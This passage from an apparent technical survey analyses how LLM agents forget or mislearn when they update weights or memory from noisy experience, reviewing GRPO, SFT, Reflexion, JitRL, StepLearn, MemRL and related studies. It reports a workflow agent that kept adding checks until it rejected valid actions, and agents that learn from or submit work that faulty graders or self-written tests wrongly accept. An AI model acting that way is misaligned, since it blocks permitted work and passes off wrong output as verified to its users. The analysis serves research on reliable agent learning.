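A second test uses facts that changed between four snapshots of Wikipedia, taken from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three stages, the methods learned from 500 changed facts. The team then tested them on 50 changed facts and 50 stable facts that never appeared in training. Scores range from 0 to 1.

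GEPA got the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also chose its prompts using a validation set that contained changed facts, which may have helped. SDFT, the most stable method in the domain test, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on stable facts. GRPO gained 0.062 on changed facts in the second stage, the most of any method that updates weights, without a matching loss on stable facts. Its average gain over the three stages was only 0.016, less than one fact out of 50. The paper's conclusion that online reinforcement learning adapts best to changed facts therefore holds only among methods that update weights, and by a small margin.

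The contrast is even weaker in a cleaned version of the test. This version removes the many changes that only edited formatting or lists, and it gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. On it, SDFT did not harm stable facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. SDPO reached 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 without training, and GRPO also reached about 0.22. GRPO's score dipped in the middle stage, where it had gained most in the original test.

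The claim that GRPO is sensitive to noisy rewards comes from a third test, in which the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and was right about half the time before training. GRPO's accuracy dropped on both past and future years. ACE did better on past years but failed on future ones, and GEPA produced only generic advice about reading financial reports. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but the last of these scores can cover only one year, with 50 test reports and a standard error of about 7 points. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%, perhaps partly because it trained on all the reports so far. GRPO, SDFT and the prompt methods had no access to earlier years.

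The team never varied the amount of reward noise. GRPO's grader was always right about which way the price had moved, and the noise came from the weak link between a report's text and the share price. The task also differed from the others in its very long inputs and one-word answers. The short answers also caused GRPO, at a higher learning rate, to collapse into always giving the more common one. A direct test would flip a known share of the rewards on one task and compare the methods at each noise level, as *Rate or Fate?* did for unit tests.

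In the last test, which comes closest to deployment, an agent works in an email program on chains of up to ten steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40.0% on three steps, 20.0% on five and 6.7% on ten.

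These results don't show whether memory or weight updates work better for agents. The models differ, GRPO wasn't included, and the fine-tuned model imitated successful attempts by larger models, so it didn't have to learn from its own mistakes. ACE built its playbook from 25 to 30 chains with none held out, so some of its gain may come from having seen the same chains before.

### Forgetting when agents update themselves

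Yu and colleagues looked for forgetting in agents that update their own workflow, skills, weights or memory. In each case the agent learned some tasks, moved on to others, and then returned to the old ones. The team compared ordinary updates with a version that protects whatever had worked before:

| What the agent updates | Order of learning | Old-task score, ordinary updates | Old-task score, with protection |
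|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple, then complex customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra, then geometry, then number theory | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory (two models) | Other mathematics, then geometry | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The workflow agent kept adding checks after failures on complex tasks, until it rejected valid actions on simple ones. Reminding it of its earlier goals and output rules improved its performance on complex tasks too, from 23.9% to 33.4%. The skill library could hold only 30 entries, and new ones pushed out older ones that were still useful. In the memory test, the score fell from 83.9% after the agent learned geometry, so learning a new task can hurt performance on old ones even when the weights are frozen.

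In the weight test, the model answered up to 1,000 medical questions at each stage and trained a LoRA adapter on the solutions that reached the right answer. The protected version added a penalty known as elastic weight consolidation,

½ Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i,old</sub>)²,

where F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i. Across two models and three subjects, it raised final scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

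Lucky answers probably made up much of the smaller model's training data. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. The model's accuracy was 29.4%, so if it either knows an answer or guesses, about four in five of its correct answers are guesses. Training reinforces the reasoning that came with them. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much this contributed to forgetting. The method also trains the model to imitate successes without penalising failures, so the result is weak evidence about GRPO.

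### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on those benchmarks fell sharply with supervised fine-tuning but barely changed with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

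Models forgot more when the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, was larger. A curve fitted to this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by method X 30% of the time, and correctly by method Y 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves X at 75% and Y at 25%. This is the closest fully correct policy to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.92. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses Y would move the model to a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the closest policy that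 always earns the reward.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) also attribute the advantage to training on the model's own current answers, because removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using only the original model's answers wasn't enough to get this reduction.

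A short, noisy stream breaks the assumptions behind the proof. The proof concerns the end of training, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues take eight optimizer steps on a task and then move on. It also assumes that the reward is correct. If a grader accepts a wrong patch, the closest policy that satisfies the grader may still produce that patch. When two actions are equally good, the original policy is already the closest successful one, but a single update still moves the agent away from it by chance, with no benefit.

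Training an agent on its own output also isn't enough to keep it close to the original model, since unfiltered self-training on household tasks made failing agents drift far away. Shenfeld and colleagues got results similar to GRPO's without penalizing wrong answers, but only because they trained on correct answers and dropped the rest.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, report much more forgetting on a longer sequence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn, from medical questions and navigation to financial charts. The last column follows from the other two:

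| Method | Average score just after learning each task | Average score at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 points |
| GSPO (clips whole answers, not tokens) | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 points |
| CPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 points |

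GRPO caused about half as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, which is still a lot. The KL penalty helped this model, but it didn't consistently raise final scores across the three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tested.

They attribute this to where GRPO measures the penalty. It compares the old and new policies on the current task, so an agent can stay close to its old behaviour in a database while its behaviour in xarray drifts unnoticed. The divergence on the old task does limit forgetting. If D is its average per token, H the maximum length of an answer and B the range of possible rewards, the average reward on the old task changes by at most

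B √(HD/2).

This guarantee is weak for long outputs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the divergence must be at most 0.00002 per token to rule out a loss of more than 0.1.

CPO avoids needing old data by assuming that an earlier task depends on the weights that changed most during it. It then penalises further changes to those weights. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final score of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters.

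Smaller studies also have mixed results. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found almost no loss of instruction-following in models after reinforcement learning. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that GRPO caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on image tasks, though still more than a negligible amount. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

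Luo and colleagues had 1,400 to 8,000 training questions per task, with known answers, so their sequence was fairly long and not especially noisy. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to deployment, with one attempt at each of 100 scenarios, and found less forgetting with weight updates than with examples in the context. Reinforcement learning is probably the better choice when an agent has to keep its old skills, but these results don't show that the agent would keep them through hundreds of noisy updates.

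### Protecting old tasks

Replay mixes stored attempts from old tasks into the training on new ones, so each update has to suit both. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four simulated tasks, including several kinds of parking. Agents trained with SAC, which learns from stored experience, kept their old skills as long as enough old samples remained in the replay buffer. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from fresh attempts, lost earlier skills after the tasks changed.

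Replay is hard to combine with policy gradients, which assume that the attempts come from the current policy. Fallah and colleagues limited how many updates an attempt could stay in the buffer. With one of their algorithms, results improved as they raised the limit from 1 to 25, but training collapsed at 50. An old attempt may therefore become unusable just when the agent starts to forget what it learned from that attempt. The agent could instead repeat the old task, if a copy of the environment still exists, or imitate its stored behaviour, as in a 2019 method that *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes. Replay also trains the agent again on accidents, such as a lucky success.

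Hou and colleagues describe methods that instead remove the part of each update that conflicts with old tasks. This targets the overlap between gradients directly, but calculating that overlap requires stored gradients or examples.

Separate adapters prevent the overlap altogether. An agent could have one adapter for each repository and load only the one it needs. Training on xarray then can't damage its database skills, and an operator can delete a bad xarray adapter without losing anything else. But useful lessons from one repository no longer carry over to the others. Each adapter also learns from fewer attempts, so lucky or unlucky results affect it more, and the system has to recognise which adapter a new task requires.

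A held-out probe is a fixed set of tasks that the agent never trains on. The system tests the agent on them after each update and stops updating if the score falls too far. The Wikipedia test used its stable facts to measure harm in this way, but not to decide when to stop updating. In the domain test, the team carried forward the checkpoint with the best score on the current task, regardless of how it did on older tasks.

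A small probe gives many false alarms. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, and the system halts an update if the score drops by 6 points or more between two tests. It would then halt about 27% of harmless updates by chance. With 500 tasks, it would halt about 1%, but running 500 agent tasks after every update is expensive. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the main burdens of updating a deployed agent's weights.

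When the probe detects a real loss, the operator can roll back to the last checkpoint that passed. The rollback must also restore the optimizer's internal state, which often stores an average of recent gradients and would otherwise keep pushing the weights in the same direction. The operator must also remove suspect attempts from the replay buffer, or the agent will train on them again. Fallah and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 20 scenarios, and at that spacing a rollback can discard 20 scenarios' worth of good lessons along with one bad one. A rollback also can't reverse what the agent did in the meantime, such as submitting a faulty patch that a user has already merged.

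## How memory-only methods use the same trajectory

An agent with frozen weights learns from an attempt only if the system stores something about it. The system can store the whole transcript, a written lesson, a record of what followed each action, or a rule that it tests before relying on it. These designs differ in how much harm one misleading attempt can do. In the A and B example, a single stored record can shift the agent's choices as much as a training step does.

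### Replaying an attempt or writing a lesson from it

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) developed what became the standard way for an agent to learn from written lessons. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated house has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then goes to desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug but overlooks the lamp. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to use one. The environment returns "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt fails.

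The simplest form of memory puts this whole transcript into the prompt for the next attempt. This loses no information, but the model has to reread every drawer search and infer what went wrong.

Reflexion adds to the agent an evaluator that scores each attempt and a language model that reads the attempt, its score and any earlier lessons, then writes a new lesson. The next attempt starts with the latest one to three lessons in the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. For household tasks, the evaluator can be a simple rule that triggers a new lesson if the agent has taken more than 30 actions, or has kept repeating one action and getting the same response.

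After the failure with the mug, the model wrote that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. It used the location but not the advice about order. Shinn and colleagues present the order as the original mistake, but the successful attempt shows that it didn't matter. In a different room, the location would be useless, and only the mistaken advice would still seem to apply.

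Lessons can still be more useful than transcripts. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than replaying the latest attempt. But the usefulness of reflections depends on the evaluator. On 50 hard programming problems, the agent solved 60% without reflection and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it.

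Bad tests cause a different problem, because when a wrong program passes, the agent stops and submits it. On a set of basic Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and the agent scored slightly lower with Reflexion than the same model did without it. On another Python benchmark, where only 1.4% of passing programs were wrong, Reflexion helped.

### Storing what followed each action

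A reflection is a single judgement about an attempt, with no count of how often its advice has worked. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents JitRL, a method that instead splits each attempt into records and calculates the agent's next choice from them. Each record contains a state, the action the agent took there, and a number for how well things went afterwards.

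To get that number, a language model reads the finished attempt and gives every action a score r<sub>t</sub>. On websites, the scores run from −3 for an action that was certainly harmful or useless to +3 for one that was certainly useful. The record then stores the return,

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …,

where γ determines how much later actions count. Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 in text adventure games and 0.1 on websites.

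Suppose the evaluator gives +2 for taking the mug, −1 for trying to go to desk 1 while already there, −2 for going to desk 2, and −3 for each attempt to use the missing lamp. If γ is 0.5, taking the mug has a return of 0.44. That return is positive even though the attempt failed, whereas GRPO would give every action in the attempt the same negative advantage. Scoring each action only helps if the evaluator's scores are right, and Li and colleagues list misplaced credit as a limitation.

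When the agent reaches a new state s, JitRL chooses an action in these steps:

1. Retrieve N(s), the stored records from the most similar states, up to a limit of 10.
2. Average their returns to get V(s), the value of the state.
3. For each candidate action a, average the returns of only those retrieved records in which the agent took a. This gives Q(s, a).
4. Calculate the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
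5. Add β times the advantage to the model's logit for the action, z(s, a). Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.
6. Draw an action from the new probabilities.

The candidates are three actions the model suggests, plus any others in the retrieved records. An action with no record gets a value of 0 or, with probability λ, the more optimistic V(s) + α/|N(s)|, where |N(s)| is the number of retrieved records. The α/|N(s)| bonus makes the agent more likely to try new actions in states where it has little experience.

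In one case, an agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The reviews were under the "Marketing" menu, but the frozen model slightly preferred "Catalog", with a logit of 0.90 against 0.70 for "Marketing". Records from earlier attempts lowered the logit for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the one for "Marketing" to 1.40. If those were the only two options, the probability of choosing "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

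### Why this is a policy update

Li and colleagues prove that step 5 solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy π′ that maximises

Σ<sub>a</sub> π′(a) A(a) − (1/β) D<sub>KL</sub>(π′ ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>).

The first term is the expected advantage and the second is a penalty for moving away from the frozen model's policy π<sub>θ</sub>. Here β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a larger β allows a larger change. (For GRPO and PPO, β was the strength itself.)

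The new probabilities must add up to one. The proof handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which adds the term μ(Σ<sub>a</sub> π′(a) − 1). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π′(a) is zero:

A(a) − (1/β)(log π′(a) − log π<sub>θ</sub>(a) + 1) + μ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π′(a) = log π<sub>θ</sub>(a) + βA(a) + a constant that is the same for every action. The best policy is therefore

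π′(a) = π<sub>θ</sub>(a) e<sup>βA(a)</sup> / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying a probability by e<sup>βA(a)</sup> is the same as adding βA(a) to its logit, which is what JitRL does. The solution is a maximum because the penalty makes the objective concave.

Training with a distance penalty moves toward the same policy that JitRL's formula gives. With β = 5 and the true advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, the formula gives A a probability of 73%, the same compromise as in the earlier example with a penalty of strength 0.2. A training method approaches this policy through many noisy updates, while JitRL recalculates it from its records at every decision.

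The solution is exact for the advantages it uses, but those advantages are estimates. Li and colleagues also prove that the estimates approach the true values as experience grows, assuming that errors in the returns average out to zero, the number of retrieved records for every action grows without limit, and the policy changes more and more slowly. In practice, JitRL uses about ten records per decision, which breaks the second assumption. An evaluator that consistently overrates one action breaks the first, however many records there are.

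### One lucky success in memory

Suppose the agent is choosing between A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and B, which succeeds 40% of the time, and its memory holds only one record, a lucky success of B with a return of 1. Then V and Q(B) are both 1. JitRL assigns A a value of 0 because the agent has never tried it, so A's advantage is −1 and B's is 0. With β = 1, the probability of choosing A falls from 50% to 27%. A training step of size 4 on the same lucky success had exactly the same effect, so memory can overfit to a single attempt just as badly as a weight update can.

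The difference appears when more records arrive, because JitRL averages them and the first one loses influence. If memory holds five records of each action, and those records match the actions' true success rates, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, and the agent chooses A 55% of the time.

This calculation uses the formula from the proof. JitRL's implementation also divides the advantages by the largest of them, ignoring signs, to make tasks with different scoring scales comparable. This makes a large difference when the advantages are small:

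| Records in memory | Probability of A, formula as proved | Probability of A, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| One success of B, A valued at 0 | 27% | 27% |
| One success of B, A given the bonus (α = 5) | 99% | 73% |
| One failure of B, A valued at 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Five of each: A succeeded 3 times, B twice | 55% | 88% |
| Five of each: A succeeded twice, B 3 times | 45% | 12% |

With five records of each action, B is ahead by luck about 17% of the time. Under the original formula, a lead of one success lowers the probability of choosing A by 5 percentage points. With rescaling, it lowers it by 38 points, because a difference of 0.2 between the two averages then has the same effect as a difference of 1. More records make the wrong action less likely to lead, but they no longer reduce the effect when it does. GRPO has a similar problem when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

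Exploration settings determine how long a chance first result affects the agent's choices. Li and colleagues gave untried actions the bonus 65% of the time in text adventures and 5% of the time on websites. With rescaling and β = 1, an agent that got lucky once with B and has not tried A would choose A 57% of the time under the text-adventure setting and 29% under the website setting. Once it tries A, the observed result replaces the assumed value of 0.

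That assumed value also means that a failure with a return of 0, as in the third row, doesn't make B look any worse than an action the agent has never tried. JitRL avoids this on websites by using negative scores. A return of −1 for B would raise the probability of A to 73%.

Choosing β is much the same trade-off as choosing a step size. With β = 5, the formula reaches the 73% compromise when the advantages are right, but one lucky success of B would cut the probability of A to below 1%. JitRL applies the same β whether an average comes from one record or ten. A more cautious rule would use a smaller β when there are few records.

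### How far a record reaches

Updating shared weights after a lucky success in xarray can change what the agent does in another repository. A JitRL record affects a decision only if the system retrieves it. Retrieval requires a similarity of at least 0.8 on websites and 0.95 in text adventures, so a record from a clearly different situation has no effect.

This locality depends on how the system describes a state. On websites, JitRL replaces names and numbers in the page address with placeholders, so the pages for editing customer 123 and customer 456 count as the same type of page. It then compares details such as filters and form entries. These broad descriptions let the agent reuse experience from other tasks, which supplied about 47% of the records it retrieved. But they also let an accident on one customer's page affect decisions on every similar page.

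All retrieved records count equally, so one that barely meets the threshold has as much influence as one from an identical state. In two text adventures, JitRL did best with 8 to 14 records per decision. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results with fewer records to noisy averages, and the worse results with more to less relevant records.

Deleting a record completely reverses its direct effect. If an operator removes the lucky success of B, the next calculation puts A back at 50%. With an adapter, the operator would have to repeat the later training. Records made after the lucky success are usually worth keeping, since they still show what happened when the agent took an action. But they may include few attempts at A, because that success made the agent avoid it.

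### Testing a rule before trusting it

The lesson about the mug and the lamp went into the next prompt untested. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates using a lesson immediately from trusting it in later attempts. Its method, StepLearn, also learns during an attempt, whereas Reflexion and JitRL learn only at the end.

Events such as an error, a change of page, or two steps in a row without progress trigger learning. In the simulated house, the message "Nothing happens" counts as an error. A small language model then proposes at most one rule, with a condition, a policy to follow, and predictions about what the agent will observe if the rule is right or wrong. After the failed attempt to use the lamp, it might propose the rule "Before using a lamp, go back to where you last saw it." It might predict that using the lamp will then change something in the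 room without causing an error.

StepLearn makes two copies of the rule. The agent can read one of them from the next step onwards, but the system deletes this copy when the attempt ends. The other is a candidate, which the agent can't see. In later attempts, the system tests the candidate as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action without seeing the candidate.
2. If the action and situation match the candidate's type, the system fixes the candidate's prediction before carrying out the action.
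3. It compares the prediction with what happens, using fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.
4. It records support, contradiction or no verdict.

Attempts that helped create or refine the rule don't count as evidence, and each remaining attempt can supply at most one verdict. This means the agent can't promote a rule by producing the same lesson repeatedly or by succeeding many times within one attempt.

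A candidate rule becomes available to the agent once at least two attempts support it and at least 67% of its verdicts are favourable. A rule with one contradiction needs three supporting attempts, because two out of three is only 66.7%. The system rejects a candidate once it has at least two contradictions and they outnumber the supporting verdicts. It also keeps monitoring promoted rules, and it records any it withdraws so that the agent doesn't immediately relearn them.

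Zhao and colleagues call these thresholds a "heuristic evidence gate", but a useless rule can pass it. Suppose the predicted effect occurs half the time whether or not the agent follows the rule. The rule then has a 25% chance of promotion after two verdicts, and about a 40% chance if testing continues until the system promotes or rejects it. Two successful predictions are therefore weak evidence, though the gate is still better than trusting every new rule immediately.

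StepLearn's test checks whether a rule's prediction comes true, not whether following the rule helps. In a recorded example, an agent on a shopping site clicked "My Account" and reached the account page. StepLearn proposed a rule to click that link, with the prediction that the page address would change and the agent would make progress. Most links change the address. The system also matches candidates by website, context and type of action, so a click on a different link could also determine whether the rule passed. The rule did pass, and the agent later reported using it in at least eight attempts, but these reports don't show that the rule changed what the agent did.

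The handling of final results also favours promotion. If a prediction is still unresolved when an attempt ends, success counts as support, but failure counts as a contradiction only if the agent was also stuck in a loop. A rule that makes no difference can therefore gain support just by being tested on easy tasks.

Monitoring rules after promotion appears to matter. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, average success on household tasks was 84.0% with monitoring and 76.4% without it. Without monitoring, success dropped from 81.3% to 67.9% between the fourth and fifth rounds. Zhao and colleagues kept the promotion test in all their experiments, so its contribution is unknown. On websites, the agent can also read up to two records of successful attempts that never went through the test, so a lucky success could still influence it.

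### Learning which memories help

Instead of testing a memory before using it, a system can use it and keep score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store each experience with the task it came from and a usefulness score Q. After the agent uses a memory and receives a reward r, the score changes to

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

For a new task, MemRL first finds memories from similar tasks, for instance the five closest matches, and then picks three of them by combining similarity and usefulness. Equal weights worked best. With similarity alone, the agent kept retrieving memories that looked relevant but didn't help, while with usefulness alone, it retrieved memories that had little to do with the task.

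MemRL updates its scores with a fixed step size, α, so they keep fluctuating, as weights do under the same condition. Zhang and colleagues show that the long-run variance of a score is at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. If a memory leads to success half the time and α is 0.1, its score fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however often the agent uses it. A plain average of the rewards would converge, but it would react more slowly if the memory became outdated.

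Credit assignment is a problem here too. If the agent reads three memories and succeeds, all three scores rise, even if only one helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ways to divide the credit.

The scores also lack a baseline. A memory that adds nothing but is retrieved for tasks the agent solves 90% of the time will score near 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that success rates rose from 21.5% for the lowest-scoring memories to 88.1% for the highest-scoring ones, but some of this difference may reflect how easy the tasks were. To separate a memory's effect from the ease of the task, the system could sometimes withhold the memory and compare the results. About 12% of the highest-scoring memories came from failed attempts, which suggests that failures can also be useful.

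Some systems train a small separate network to choose which stored cases to show the language model. The language model stays frozen, but noisy results can still push the network's weights in the wrong direction.

*RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) filters what it writes to memory. It assigns each task to a branch of memory for similar tasks, and an automatic checker scores the agent's answer. RIZZ stores only answers that score high enough as examples, and turns batches of them into general rules. It also stores informative failures as specific mistakes to avoid, but shows them only for tasks in the same branch. Successful examples and rules can be used in other branches, so a lucky success can reach more branches than an unlucky failure.

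RIZZ also counts how often each rule has helped or harmed. It multiplies the rule's similarity to the current task by

1 + 0.3 × (times helpful − times harmful),

with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 3. This depends on the difference between the counts, not the rate. A rule with 50 helpful and 43 harmful uses gets the same top weight as one with seven helpful uses and no harmful ones. If each success counts as helpful, a rule with no effect would also reach the maximum after 14 successes and 6 failures on fairly easy tasks.

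The checkers in these experiments were mostly the benchmarks' own scoring methods, many of which compare an answer with the correct one. A deployed agent rarely has the correct answer. Goel and colleagues found that removing either RIZZ's stored memory or its separate branches lowered its score. They didn't test a version that stores unchecked answers, so these results don't show how much the filter helps.

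### What memory provides without a filter

An operator can delete a single entry from any system that stores text or records separately, but this fully fixes the problem only if nothing else was derived from that entry. If RIZZ has already turned a lucky success into a rule, deleting the original example leaves the rule in place. The system therefore has to record which attempts each rule came from, as StepLearn does.

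A lesson stored in memory has a local effect only if the agent retrieves it selectively. A Reflexion lesson is always in the prompt during the next attempt, so it affects every decision, including those it isn't relevant to. A playbook that an agent reads before every task can spread a bad lesson as widely as a weight update.

Averaging requires comparable results for the same action, rule or memory. JitRL and MemRL have such results, but a set of reflections doesn't. If one lesson is to search the whole directory and another is to open the most likely file, the model has to choose between them without knowing how often either worked.

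None of these features corrects a grader that makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the grader marks every failure of B as a success, so all five records of B show success, while A succeeds three times out of five. JitRL's formula lowers the probability of A to 40%, or to 12% with rescaling, and further records make the preference for B more stable. Weight updates went wrong in the same way with this grader. A filter using the same grader would let all of these records through.

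Catching such an error requires evidence that doesn't depend on the grader. StepLearn gets some by checking its predictions against changes in the environment. But if a rule predicts that a patch will pass the tests, and the tests accept a wrong patch, the prediction still comes true and the check misses the error.

Filters also delay good lessons. A StepLearn rule needs support from at least two later attempts before the agent can use it in a new attempt. With one attempt per task, a correct rule from the fifth issue in the xarray stream would be available for the eighth at the earliest, and only if the sixth and seventh both tested it.

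## How memory goes wrong on noisy experience

Freezing an agent's weights prevents a misleading attempt from changing the model, but the agent still reads the stored attempt, or a lesson drawn from it, and tends to act on it. Its next attempt then goes into memory too, so an error can spread from record to record, much as a feedback loop grows stronger when an agent trains on its own text.

### Copying similar cases

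Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this with three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. For each new task, each agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks and reads what it did on them.

The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following". The correlation doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. In a more direct test, the team added random noise to the 180 correct paths that the driving agent normally started with in memory. The agent's success rate dropped rapidly within the first 500 cases, even though no new records entered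 memory.

The team then compared four rules for what to store:

| What enters memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new record was worse than storing none. At 13.0% accuracy, about seven in eight of the hospital agent's new records were wrong. Having a language model approve records helped that agent a lot, but left the driving agent performing worse than it did with its starting memory. The last row is close to a best case because its rule requires knowing the correct answers.

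A simple model shows how far such errors can spread. Suppose an agent reads one randomly chosen record before each task, and succeeds 80% of the time if the record is correct and 30% if it is wrong. If a share m of its records are correct, it succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5m. When it stores every attempt, both m and its success rate drift towards 60%, the value at which m = 0.3 + 0.5m, even if memory started without errors. Storing only correct attempts keeps success at 80%. If a judge chooses what to store, and approves 90% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones, success settles at about 73%. The agent doesn't end up failing every time, because it sometimes succeeds despite a bad example, but collecting more experience doesn't help it.

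Deleting records can undo some of the damage. One method deletes a record once the agent has used it at least five times with poor average results. When those results were judged against correct answers, this raised the hospital agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because useful records were deleted too. Another method, deleting records that the agent seldom retrieves, requires no judge. It cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy, but it doesn't remove wrong records that the agent retrieves often.

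### How a deleted rule comes back

A rule deleted from an agent's memory can return if a model infers it again from transcripts of the agent following it. In Reflexion, an agent that failed to examine a mug under a lamp wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, although the order didn't matter. If the agent follows this advice in ten other rooms and succeeds in eight, a model that reads those transcripts will find eight successes in which the agent located the lamp first. It may then infer the same rule, even if an operator has deleted the original.

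Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". The old rule influences an attempt, the attempt is recorded, and a model writes a new rule from the record. This can happen even if the model never sees the old rule. The eight successes also make the rule look well supported, even though no attempt tested the opposite order. StepLearn's gate guards against this by testing a rule on attempts in which the agent can't see it.

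A model that writes lessons can also pick up a mistake directly from the reasoning in a transcript. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) measured a similar effect within conversations. An analyser model worked out what the user wanted, and an assistant used the analysis to answer. When the analyser saw only the user's messages, the assistant solved 80% of mathematics problems and 53% of coding problems. When the analyser also saw the assistant's earlier messages, the figures fell to 40% and 11%. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. These are single runs on small sets of problems, but the differences are large.

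Hiding the agent's side of the record seldom works for agents that use tools. When the same team removed all assistant messages in a customer-service test, success fell to 0% because those messages also held the results of the agent's tool calls. A lesson writer could read only the actions and results, without the reasoning, but the record would still contain any mistaken actions.

### Trajectories, rules or both

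Wang and colleagues compared what an agent should keep. They used household tasks (ALFWorld), a simulated web shop and simulated science experiments, with three models on each. Every agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after each round the team froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The final results, with the last column averaging all nine combinations, were:

| What the agent keeps | Household, Llama-4-Scout | Household, Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household, Gemma-4-31B | Average of nine |
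|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Trajectories | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 53.5% |
| Written rules and summaries | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 49.0% |
| Both | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% | 49.3% |
| Rules collected by ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 45.0% |
| Trajectories, with temporary rules | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 59.9% |

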